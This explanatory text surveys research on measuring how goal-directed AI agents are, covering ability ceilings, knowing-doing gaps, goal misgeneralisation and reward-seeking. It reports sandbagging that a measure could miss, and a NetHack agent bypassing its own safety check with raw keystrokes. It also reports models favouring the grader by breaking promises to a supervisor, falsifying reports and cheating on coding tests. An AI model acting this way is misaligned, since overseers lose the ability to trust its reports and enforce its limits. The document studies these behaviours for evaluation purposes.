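The ceiling rests on the assumption that the model can work out how the steps fit together. A model that can measure blocks but can't work out that it should measure them before building will have a high ceiling and build poor towers, so it will get a low score however strongly it pursues the goal of building a tall one.

Everitt and colleagues found from their experiment records that the models almost always had the right general idea. But in the three two-tower tasks, all the models needed a hint before they reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

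The researchers also tested whether the longer conversation in a full task could explain the drop in performance. They asked the Gemini models to estimate the height of each block in turn, and then to build, all in one conversation. The models generally did better than when they got the whole task at once, and often about as well as in the separate tests. So the length of the conversation was usually not the main problem, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some of the long conversations. But giving a model the steps one at a time also tells it what to do next. That would help a model that was bad at planning as well as one that was inclined to skip steps, so we can't tell from this experiment which problem the models had.

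More recent studies suggest that failures to combine skills are common. *STaD* (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that some seemed competent at every step in isolation but failed when they had to apply the same knowledge in context. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found this kind of failure in 33% to 48% of families of maths problems, depending on the model, or 24% to 37% after removing grading errors, such as correct answers in an unexpected format. The researchers then gave another small model, Qwen3-8B, a plan and the correct answer to every intermediate step for 18 families they had confirmed as real failures. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts, so the last stage was usually within a small model's ability when it had this help.

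A tester could check for this problem by giving the agent a plan but no answers. If its score rises to about 1, it probably had trouble planning. Even then, the plan may have worked partly as a reminder not to skip steps the agent already knew to take.

### Effort on small tasks and large ones

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, so the separate tests show roughly what a model can do. If a model is just as careless in the separate tests as in the large task, the ceiling will be too low and the model will look more goal-directed than it is. The ceiling can also be too high, which makes a model look less goal-directed than it is. For example, a model that gets stuck in a measuring loop during a separate test may estimate a block's height very accurately by accident, but the loop may not occur in the large task.

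An agent may also be unable to put as much effort into each part of a large task as into the same part alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting several unrelated questions in one prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked separately. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points when given ten such questions at once. The questions did not depend on each other, so the model had no overall plan to work out. Length limits don't explain the drop either, since nearly all responses stayed within them.

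In models with publicly available weights, the researchers could count how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning went into each question. With k questions in the prompt, the reasoning for each was roughly

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

of its usual length, where T(k) is the number of tokens spent on a question that shares the prompt with k − 1 others. The typical value of m was −0.54, so with ten questions each one got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Easy questions survived the cut, but those that normally needed long reasoning often failed. Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget, and they don't know what causes it.

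It is unclear whether such a budget limits a model's ability or its goal-directedness. Nobody told the models to think less, and an agent that leaves available resources unused is not fully goal-directed by Everitt and colleagues' definition. But if a model cannot adjust its budget, its real ability on a long task is lower than the separate tests suggest, and the ceiling should be lower too. Splitting the demanding questions into smaller groups largely prevented the loss of accuracy, which confirms that the models could answer them, but not that they could have chosen to think longer when given all ten at once. A tester could check this by asking a model to spend more time on each question and seeing whether it does.

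Training can also change how much a given cut in reasoning matters. Li and colleagues compared versions of the model OLMo 3 7B from three stages of training. Reasoning shrank at similar rates in all three, but the version from the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost substantially less accuracy as a result. A drop in performance on a larger task therefore depends on both how much a model reasons and how efficiently it does so.

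### A preference for finishing quickly

Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly. Each extra measurement of a block makes the response longer, so this training could lead a model to stop early even when its instructions set no limit. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), agents typically learn to complete tasks in as few interactions as possible, so they often explore too little.

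In the five-block example, going from one reading per block to perfect knowledge adds only about 0.3 cm to the tower. A model that gives even slight weight to avoiding extra readings might sensibly stop at one reading per block. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh a particular goal against general ones such as saving energy. They argue that the measure is still useful because it is meant to show how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A low score is then accurate, but it doesn't show that the model pursues goals weakly in general. The model may be pursuing both a tall tower and a short answer, and doing well at the combination.

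A tester could look for such a preference by reducing the number of steps needed to measure the blocks carefully. For example, one action could return ten readings of a block at once. If the model then built towers close to the greatest height its abilities allow, its earlier towers were probably lower because it was avoiding extra steps. If it still ignored the readings, the tester would need another explanation.

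### Agents that hide their ability

The forum post *GDM paper* suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging, since an unexpectedly low score could be a sign that a model is holding back. This would catch a model that does well in the separate tests and then underperforms in the full task, but not one that holds back in both. Suppose an agent can measure blocks perfectly but reports wrong heights in the separate test, so the simulation puts its ceiling at 15.5 cm. If it then builds towers of 15.5 cm, it scores 1, the same as Agent B, which is doing its best. The measure would expose the agent only if it built a taller tower, which would raise its score above 1.

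## Comparing what an agent knows about a game with how it plays

A tester can't easily calculate a performance ceiling for a game like chess, so it is simpler to start by asking the agent about the game and then watching it play. When a queen can safely capture a rook, a beginner asked for the best move suggests pushing a pawn, and does the same in the game. A sandbagger that answers honestly names the capture but doesn't play it.

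Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where an agent can state the right move or rule but doesn't act on it. They mostly study it in language models, which can both answer questions and play. The Othello model couldn't be tested this way because it can only output the names of squares. A gap shows that ignorance doesn't fully explain the agent's poor play, but the agent may still have been trying to play well.

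### Five questions about NetHack

In the computer game NetHack, a character explores a randomly generated dungeon, and death ends the game for good. NetHack is one of six games in *BALROG*, a set used to test language models. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) noticed that models kept making mistakes in NetHack that they could warn against when asked. The researchers wrote five questions about mistakes that new players make.

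| What the question asks about | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | It can cause blindness, hallucination or death |
| Eating too much | The character may choke to death |
| Climbing the stairs on level 1 | The game ends immediately |
| Using a wand of invisibility on a monster | The monster becomes harder to fight |
| Praying to an angry god | The god punishes the character |

Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models these questions, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. They graded by hand whether each answer was accurate, whether the model concluded that players should avoid the behaviour, and whether the model avoided it in its own games. A model could reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, was wrong about what rotten food does but still advised against eating it.

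If partly correct conclusions count as correct, all seven models knew to avoid rotten food, but five ate it anyway. Paglieri and colleagues give leaving the dungeon by the first staircase as an example of the knowing-doing gap, but it is a weaker one because most of the models that did this had not shown that they knew it was a mistake. Of the six that left, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had recognised the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B described the consequence accurately but did not conclude that players should avoid it, and the other three got both the consequence and the conclusion wrong.

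In 11 of the 35 combinations of model and question, the situation never came up in play. The grade totals for the other 24 are as follows.

| Model's conclusion | Avoided the mistake | Made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 6 |

Models that reached the right conclusion made the mistake about half the time, compared with nearly always for models that reached the wrong one. Knowledge therefore seems to have helped, although the sample was small, with 24 cases from seven models.

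The questions were also easier than the game. The right answer to all five was "avoid it", so a model that warned against everything would have got full marks. The question about rotten food told the model that the food was rotten, but the game screen doesn't show how old a corpse is. A player has to remember when the monster died, and the models saw only the last 16 observations. They also had to name their next action straight away, with no instruction to reason in writing first. Some may not have realised they were about to eat rotten food. A fairer test would show a model the exact screen it faced in play and ask what would happen if it ate now.

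### NetHack since 2024

None of those models came close to winning. *BALROG* scores a NetHack game by how often human players who got equally far went on to win, and the best model of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 1.78% when it chose every basic move itself and 4.64% when it could call ready-made skills written in code. It reached the dungeon's second level in about a third of its games with basic moves and in 94% with the skills. GPT-5 had the same knowledge of NetHack from training in both conditions, so some of its trouble with basic moves must have come from turning that knowledge into long sequences of moves, unless the skills contained knowledge it lacked.

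GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer tests also give agents more resources. *PRO-LONG* (2026), for instance, has GPT and Claude models play five games of NetHack in a row, with tools for writing files and running programs. Scores from such tests are hard to compare with those from 2024.

A recent example suggests that there is still a gap between what an agent knows about a game and how it plays. In NetHack, praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 whose own control program refuses risky prayers. Early on, the agent bypassed the program by sending raw keystrokes, prayed with 3 of its 18 hit points left, and died with a score of 576. Later, with a written rule to pray only through the program, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, prayed with 8 of its 94 hit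 points left, recovered fully, and finished with 25,822 points. Even so, later agents sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

### A simpler game

NetHack is so complicated that it is hard to establish what a model knew when it acted. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler game, where a short calculation gives the right action. In this game, called a multi-armed bandit, the player presses one of several buttons at each step. Each button gives random rewards around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player has 50 steps to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the best button found so far is safe, but an untested button might give more.

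A standard way to balance the two is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. In the version that appears in one of the model's replies, each button a has the value

$$\mathrm{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where r̄ is the button's average reward so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest value. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed and infinite for a button the player has never pressed.

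Suppose a player has made ten presses on a machine with three buttons.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| Green | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

The rule picks green. Without the green button, it would pick blue, which has paid less than red on average but which the player has tested only twice.

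Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the values and then act on them. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. Because it struggled with logarithms and square roots, the researchers counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. Pressing the button with the highest value (green in the example) counted as optimal. Pressing a button that was only the best of those already tried (blue) counted as greedy, and pressing any other button, such as red, counted as "other".

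The calculation was correct in 87% of steps, but on any reading of the reported figures, the model took the greedy action far more often than the optimal one. Schmied and colleagues report 58% greedy actions and 21% optimal ones, but they are inconsistent about what these are percentages of. In their chart, both figures are in a row that adds up to 87%, so they would be shares of all steps, with other actions making up the remaining 8%. Among correctly calculated steps alone, that is about 67% greedy and 24% optimal. Elsewhere they describe the 58% as a share of the correct steps, give 64% for the same quantity in the introduction, and put correct calculations at 89% in an appendix.

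### What the model failed to do

By these definitions, a greedy action can be suboptimal only while some button is untried, because once the player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best overall. So nearly all of Gemma2 27B's gap came from returning to a button it had already tried when, under the rule, it should have tried a new one.

One reply that Schmied and colleagues print shows how this could happen. The model had pressed the blue button four times, the green one seven times and the others never. It gave the untried buttons an infinite value and said it would explore them later, but then wrote that green had the highest value. This is scored as a correct calculation followed by a wrong action, although the reasoning went wrong before the model acted. "Knowing" in this experiment means writing down the right values, which a model can do without drawing the obvious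 conclusion from them.

The result also depends on the candidate goal. Schmied and colleagues told the model to follow UCB, and it did that badly, but it is less clear that it did badly at collecting reward. UCB starts by trying every button once, which takes 20 of the 50 steps when there are 20 buttons. In that setting, Gemma2 27B playing without the rule lost less reward than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short, since the benefits of exploring come later. But an agent whose only goal was total reward over 50 steps might have had good reason to ignore the rule.

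When free to choose among ten buttons and reason in writing, Gemma2 9B and 27B tried about 65% of the buttons, and Gemma2 2B tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter. When Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB algorithm. It could evidently use information about the buttons well but lacked a tendency to seek it out.

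### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues next trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the bandit games, rewarding reasoning and actions that led to good results. Both models lost less reward afterwards. Gemma2 2B also explored more, although the number of buttons it tried fell early in training before rising. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button during training raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

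They also trained Gemma2 2B on tic-tac-toe, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average return against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game (−0.95) to drawing on average (0.0). Part of this improvement depended on the prompt, which listed the legal moves. Without the list, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent, so some of its remaining weakness was in working out which moves were legal.

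Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But they report the UCB test only for the 27B model and the training results only for the smaller ones, so the smaller models may have learned to act on what they already knew or may have learned more about the games.

*PaperGuide* (2026) comes closer to separating these. It runs a similar test, with only three buttons, on two 7-billion-parameter models: PaperGuide-7B, an agent trained to read research papers efficiently, and the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. PaperGuide-7B worked out the best button in 16.5% of steps and Qwen in 13.7%. When they had worked it out, PaperGuide-7B pressed that button 50.3% of the time and Qwen 41.6%, compared with a third for random pressing. The trained agent was therefore somewhat better at acting on a correct calculation, but both models' main problem was that they seldom calculated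 correctly.

### Three explanations of the gap

A model that states a rule but breaks it may be pursuing the goal only weakly, may be unable to carry out a procedure it can describe, or may be repeating a habit from its training text. A tester would expect different results under each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Weak pursuit | Encouragement or higher stakes lead to more right actions, without any help with the calculation |
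| Inability to carry out the procedure | Errors become more common in longer calculations and disappear when a program does the steps |
| Habit | The model repeats a familiar action even after the rewards change |

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, favour inability. They describe models that can write a correct algorithm as computer code but make mistakes when they try to follow it themselves, typically by losing track of a variable as its value changes. People have the same trouble. Most of us can explain long division, and many of us would still slip up on 12,345 divided by 42. In the textbook's view, language models were built to process language by association, and nothing in their design makes them good at running an algorithm step by step. The remedy is to let the model write the program and have an ordinary computer run it.

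This fits GPT-5's better results with coded skills in NetHack, but it fits Gemma2 27B's bandit games less well. If Gemma2 had been losing track of numbers, its wrong presses should have been spread across many buttons, but 58% of its steps were greedy and only about 8% were "other" actions. Comparing a few numbers with infinity is also a very easy calculation. A tester could settle this by having a program calculate the values and display the name of the best button. If the model still pressed its usual button, poor arithmetic could not be the reason.

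Weak pursuit, in the sense of saving effort, does not explain the greedy actions either, because pressing an untried button takes no more work than pressing a familiar one. In Blocksworld, by contrast, taking one more measurement makes a response longer. A different goal is a more plausible explanation, because a model trying to get a good reward on every press would act much as Gemma2 27B did.

The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, showed direct evidence of habit. Schmied and colleagues gave the models histories of play in which one action was repeated up to 100 times. With many repetitions, Gemma2 2B chose that action 96% of the time, even when it had led to low rewards. They suspect this comes from training on text, where copying a pattern is often the best prediction. Reinforcement learning reduced the habit. Gemma2 27B copied the frequent action only 14% of the time, so it was not simply repeating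 whatever it had seen most. It may still have had a subtler habit of sticking with what had worked.

Such a habit is hard to distinguish from a desire for immediate reward, because both make the agent press the same button again. One way to separate them would be to tell the agent that the next ten presses are practice and won't count. An agent that wants immediate reward would lose nothing by trying other buttons, while an agent with the habit would probably keep pressing the same one.

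Studies from outside games suggest that gaps between knowledge and action have varied causes. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an external tool when a task requires one. It took the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For one large Qwen3 model, the difference was 42.58 points in the ordinary version and 1.96 in the version that reasons before answering. Reasoning first apparently helped the model turn correct judgements into tool calls, but the two versions were also trained differently, which may have changed their behaviour.

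Caution can also create a gap between what a model knows and what it does. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment and found that they mentioned the correct next step but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest because it committed to an action more readily, but that action was often wrong, so a small gap is not always a good sign. A model may also mention a step without believing it is right, just as a doctor may mention a treatment in order to reject it.

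### Knowing the problem but not the remedy

An agent can know a lot about a game without knowing how to play it well. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models the rulebook, card list and map for the card game Earthborne Rangers and let them play it 10 or 30 times. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted. An expert human scores about 20 points out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below that and did not improve with practice. If they lacked knowledge, it was knowledge of strategy, since they had been given the rules.

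In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tried to measure knowledge and action separately in one long game. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six things can go wrong, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them. Every week it has to write down what it thinks is happening before it can place an order. Another language model then checks which problems the agent named.

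To score the orders, Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's total cost C with the costs of two other players:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The simple player tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores the warning signs. The reference player gets the same information as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, and simulates about 200 possible futures before ordering. In one game, the simple player spent $9,101, the reference player spent an average of $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore closed 26% of the gap between the two players' spending, for a score of 0.26. The formula resembles Everitt and colleagues' measure, but a score of 1 here means matching a specially built program rather than an estimate of what the agent itself could do.

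| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models usually identified a problem in the week it began, but two of them spent more on average than a player that ignored every sign, apparently because they overreacted. In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognized a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It responded by using air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 extra units, when customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 units were already on their way.

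Deb and Krishnan also counted how often stock ran out in weeks when a model had named a real problem. Stock ran out in 24% to 34% of those weeks, but this rate is a poor measure of failure to act. Stock ran out less often in weeks when models missed a problem, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage may also have resulted from an order placed weeks earlier.

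Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting, not in working out what was going on. But a model can recognize that a port is blocked without knowing how much to order while it is blocked. The reference player has an advantage in choosing orders because it knows the exact probabilities behind each problem, while the models get only a description in words. In another game, Claude Sonnet 5 had noticed the congestion and had run out of stock, but it wrote that it already had 104 units on the way and that ordering more would be excessive, so it ordered nothing. Those units were stuck behind the congested port. The bad order followed from what the model had written, so the mistake was in its belief about the remedy. To tell such cases from a real knowing-doing gap, a tester would have to ask the agent for the best order as well as the diagnosis.

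## Changing the situation to see which goal the agent follows

Many agents can only act, so a tester can't ask them what they know. Their behaviour in training may also fit several goals equally well. Suppose that in a chess agent's training games, the side that captures more pieces always wins. A tester can then tell whether the agent's goal is to win or to capture pieces only by finding a position in which winning requires giving up a queen. Reversing the rule of tic-tac-toe distinguished the minimax player from the table player in the same way.

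Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Let R be the intended reward, R′ a rival that fits the training equally well, and π the agent's policy. In the definition that Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, adopt,

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in the new situation},$$

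where the superscript marks the best policy for that reward. The feedback in training can be entirely correct, as it was in the chess example, where every rewarded game really was a win. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training which is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce such an agent. It does not follow that this will happen often, since the learning method may happen to favour the intended goal.

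### Two ways to fail

An agent may do badly in a new situation because it has lost its skill there, or because it still has the skill but uses it to pursue a different goal. People usually measure robustness with one number, the drop in performance in new situations, which doesn't separate these two cases. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short forum post, proposed two axes instead, roughly capability and alignment. Mikulik developed the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger. Making capability more robust is not always an improvement, because a confused system may do less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

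Mikulik admitted that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. A commenter, William_S, suggested inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situation, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to match the agent on that reward. The inferred reward depends on what the tester assumes about the agent's mistakes, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. Another commenter replied that, in practice, a little extra training or a different prompt can often show which kind of failure occurred.

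*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed through lack of capability in one test and through pursuing the wrong goal in another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every game. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one, and it could see its rewards. In training, a bot that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

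The situation called for noticing the penalties and searching for the right order, which is a somewhat different skill from following a bot. Shah and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent could do the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. For the sphere agent, they rely mostly on the abilities it visibly kept, such as getting around obstacles.

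### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They credit Mikulik and Hubinger's group as perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish an agent's capability from its pursuit of a goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 randomly generated training levels, but in a random place in the test levels. In the test, the agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

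When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Adam Shimi, commenting on a forum post about the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing that these failures fell by about two thirds. Shimi also noted that the agent died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew, so a gain on one of Mikulik's axes may have come with a loss on the other. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

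An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so researchers need to check whether the coins it gets are accidental, as well as how often it misses them. Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels and compared it with a program that chose at random among three actions, each a move or jump to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

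Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments of this kind.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Second maze | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

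A little variety in training helped less in the first maze than it had in CoinRun. The agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the researchers let the cheese appear across a fairly large region of the corner.

The second maze has no correct answer, because the training didn't determine whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines. Its result also doesn't carry over to other agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. In these agents, shape tended to matter more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training often kept some influence after the second, so a tester who knows only an agent's latest training may overlook a likely alternative goal.

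Brown and Young then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that it had never seen. They gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B was σ(score of A − score of B), as in chess ratings. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the rest. The agents had therefore not simply become erratic, even though training had not required these choices to be consistent. But a consistent order of preference could come from a goal or from learned attractions to certain shapes and colours.

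### A goal or only a habit

The CoinRun agent may have no goal, only a habit of running right. The program that only ran right collected almost as many coins. Armstrong and colleagues show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with a coin in plain view behind it. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that training favoured "move right" because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

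Another experiment ruled out reaching the wall at the end as the agent's goal. The agent's network had two outputs, a choice of action and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The two outputs had generalised differently, so it is hard to say that the network as a whole had one goal. The result fits both a goal of getting as far right as possible and a habit of moving right.

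The definitions don't settle the matter. Shah and colleagues don't require an agent to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues require the agent description to fit better than the device description, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues, but they calculated this only for grid paths they had generated to imitate the different failures, not for CoinRun. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 when it headed efficiently for the wrong square and about 0.07 when it wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route.

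The first maze is better evidence of a goal. That type of maze has only one route between any two places, and the route to the corner often leads away from it first. An agent that reliably gets to the corner in mazes it has never seen must be doing more than pushing up and right.

A tester could build CoinRun levels where the only route to the right-hand end starts by going left. An agent aiming for the end should take the detour, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck at the obstacle. But the agent might also get stuck because it never learned to plan such a route. To check, the tester could briefly train a copy of the agent, rewarding it for taking these detours. If the copy learned almost at once, lack of skill would be unlikely to explain the original's failure.

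Psychologists use a different test, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to perform an action for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants any, and watches whether it keeps performing the action when the action no longer produces food. The rat should stop if it was acting to get the food and continue if it was acting from habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early experiments changed only the value of outcomes. An animal could pass by storing which situations tend to follow one another, even if it couldn't plan a new route. The detour test changes the route instead, so it can detect that inability.

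The CoinRun agent could not be given a devaluation test without modification, because it had no memory and received no information about rewards during play. The sphere agent had both, and its encounter with the bot that went the wrong way was close to such a test. The agent kept following the bot even after this started to bring penalties, which suggests that it was not following the bot for the reward. It may have been acting from habit, or it may have acquired a goal of staying with the bot. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes devaluation experiments for AI agents but warns that behaviour in such simple tasks does little to narrow down the explanation, because an agent can solve them in many ways. It therefore relies on further interventions.

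### Changing what a model believes about its reward

For a language model, an important alternative to the intended goal is doing what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. A model that does what users want and one that does what it thinks the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) separated these two goals by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

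If a prompt states that the grader and another party want different things, a capable model may recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, that described both parties' preferences as established facts. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because a model might have just imitated it.

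The first preferences were about trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Any of these models can type both, so skill doesn't decide which one it uses. For each style f, one copy of the model learned that the grader wanted f and the other party wanted the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

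A model with a fixed habit of using single quotes would use them in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that sided with the other party would have a negative gap. The documents had to set two parties against each other because, in a preliminary version that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

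Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared four parties in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, an invented EU regulation. They trained a separate copy for each combination of six pairs, three styles and two directions, or 36 copies per stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest stage to the latest. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but mixed in two of the other tests.

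In the promise test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model received new documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy received documents saying the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

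| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model was more honest than the early one when both believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a tester who ran only that condition would have thought that training had improved the model. A second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

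To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

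Growing capability could produce a similar trend. If the model had always preferred the grader but became better at remembering the documents, its grader gap would grow. The steady gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model indifferent between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues investigated this and several other explanations separately and found that none accounted for the change. The evidence that the preference itself grew still comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else.

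### Designing a test

Suppose a tester wants to know which goal the chess agent introduced at the beginning learned to pursue. It is best to list the rival goals before seeing how the agent behaves in the new situation, because afterwards the tester can find some goal that fits almost any behavior. The list might include winning, capturing pieces, giving check and finishing quickly, plus a habit such as always recapturing. Similar goals are easy to overlook. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry about models seeking reward neglect several related motivations that are at least as plausible. Software can do part of this work. For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues used software that found two reward functions consistent with the training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and could show a person a picture of each to choose from. After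 the choice and 100,000 more training steps, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Next, the tester looks for positions where the goals lead to different moves, and writes down the move each goal predicts. In one position, a move that captures nothing might force checkmate, while another move would capture an undefended queen. An agent that wants to win should force checkmate, and one that wants to capture pieces should take the queen. The tester can then replace the queen with less valuable pieces, down to a pawn. An agent that passes up a pawn to force checkmate, but not a queen, may care about both goals to some extent.

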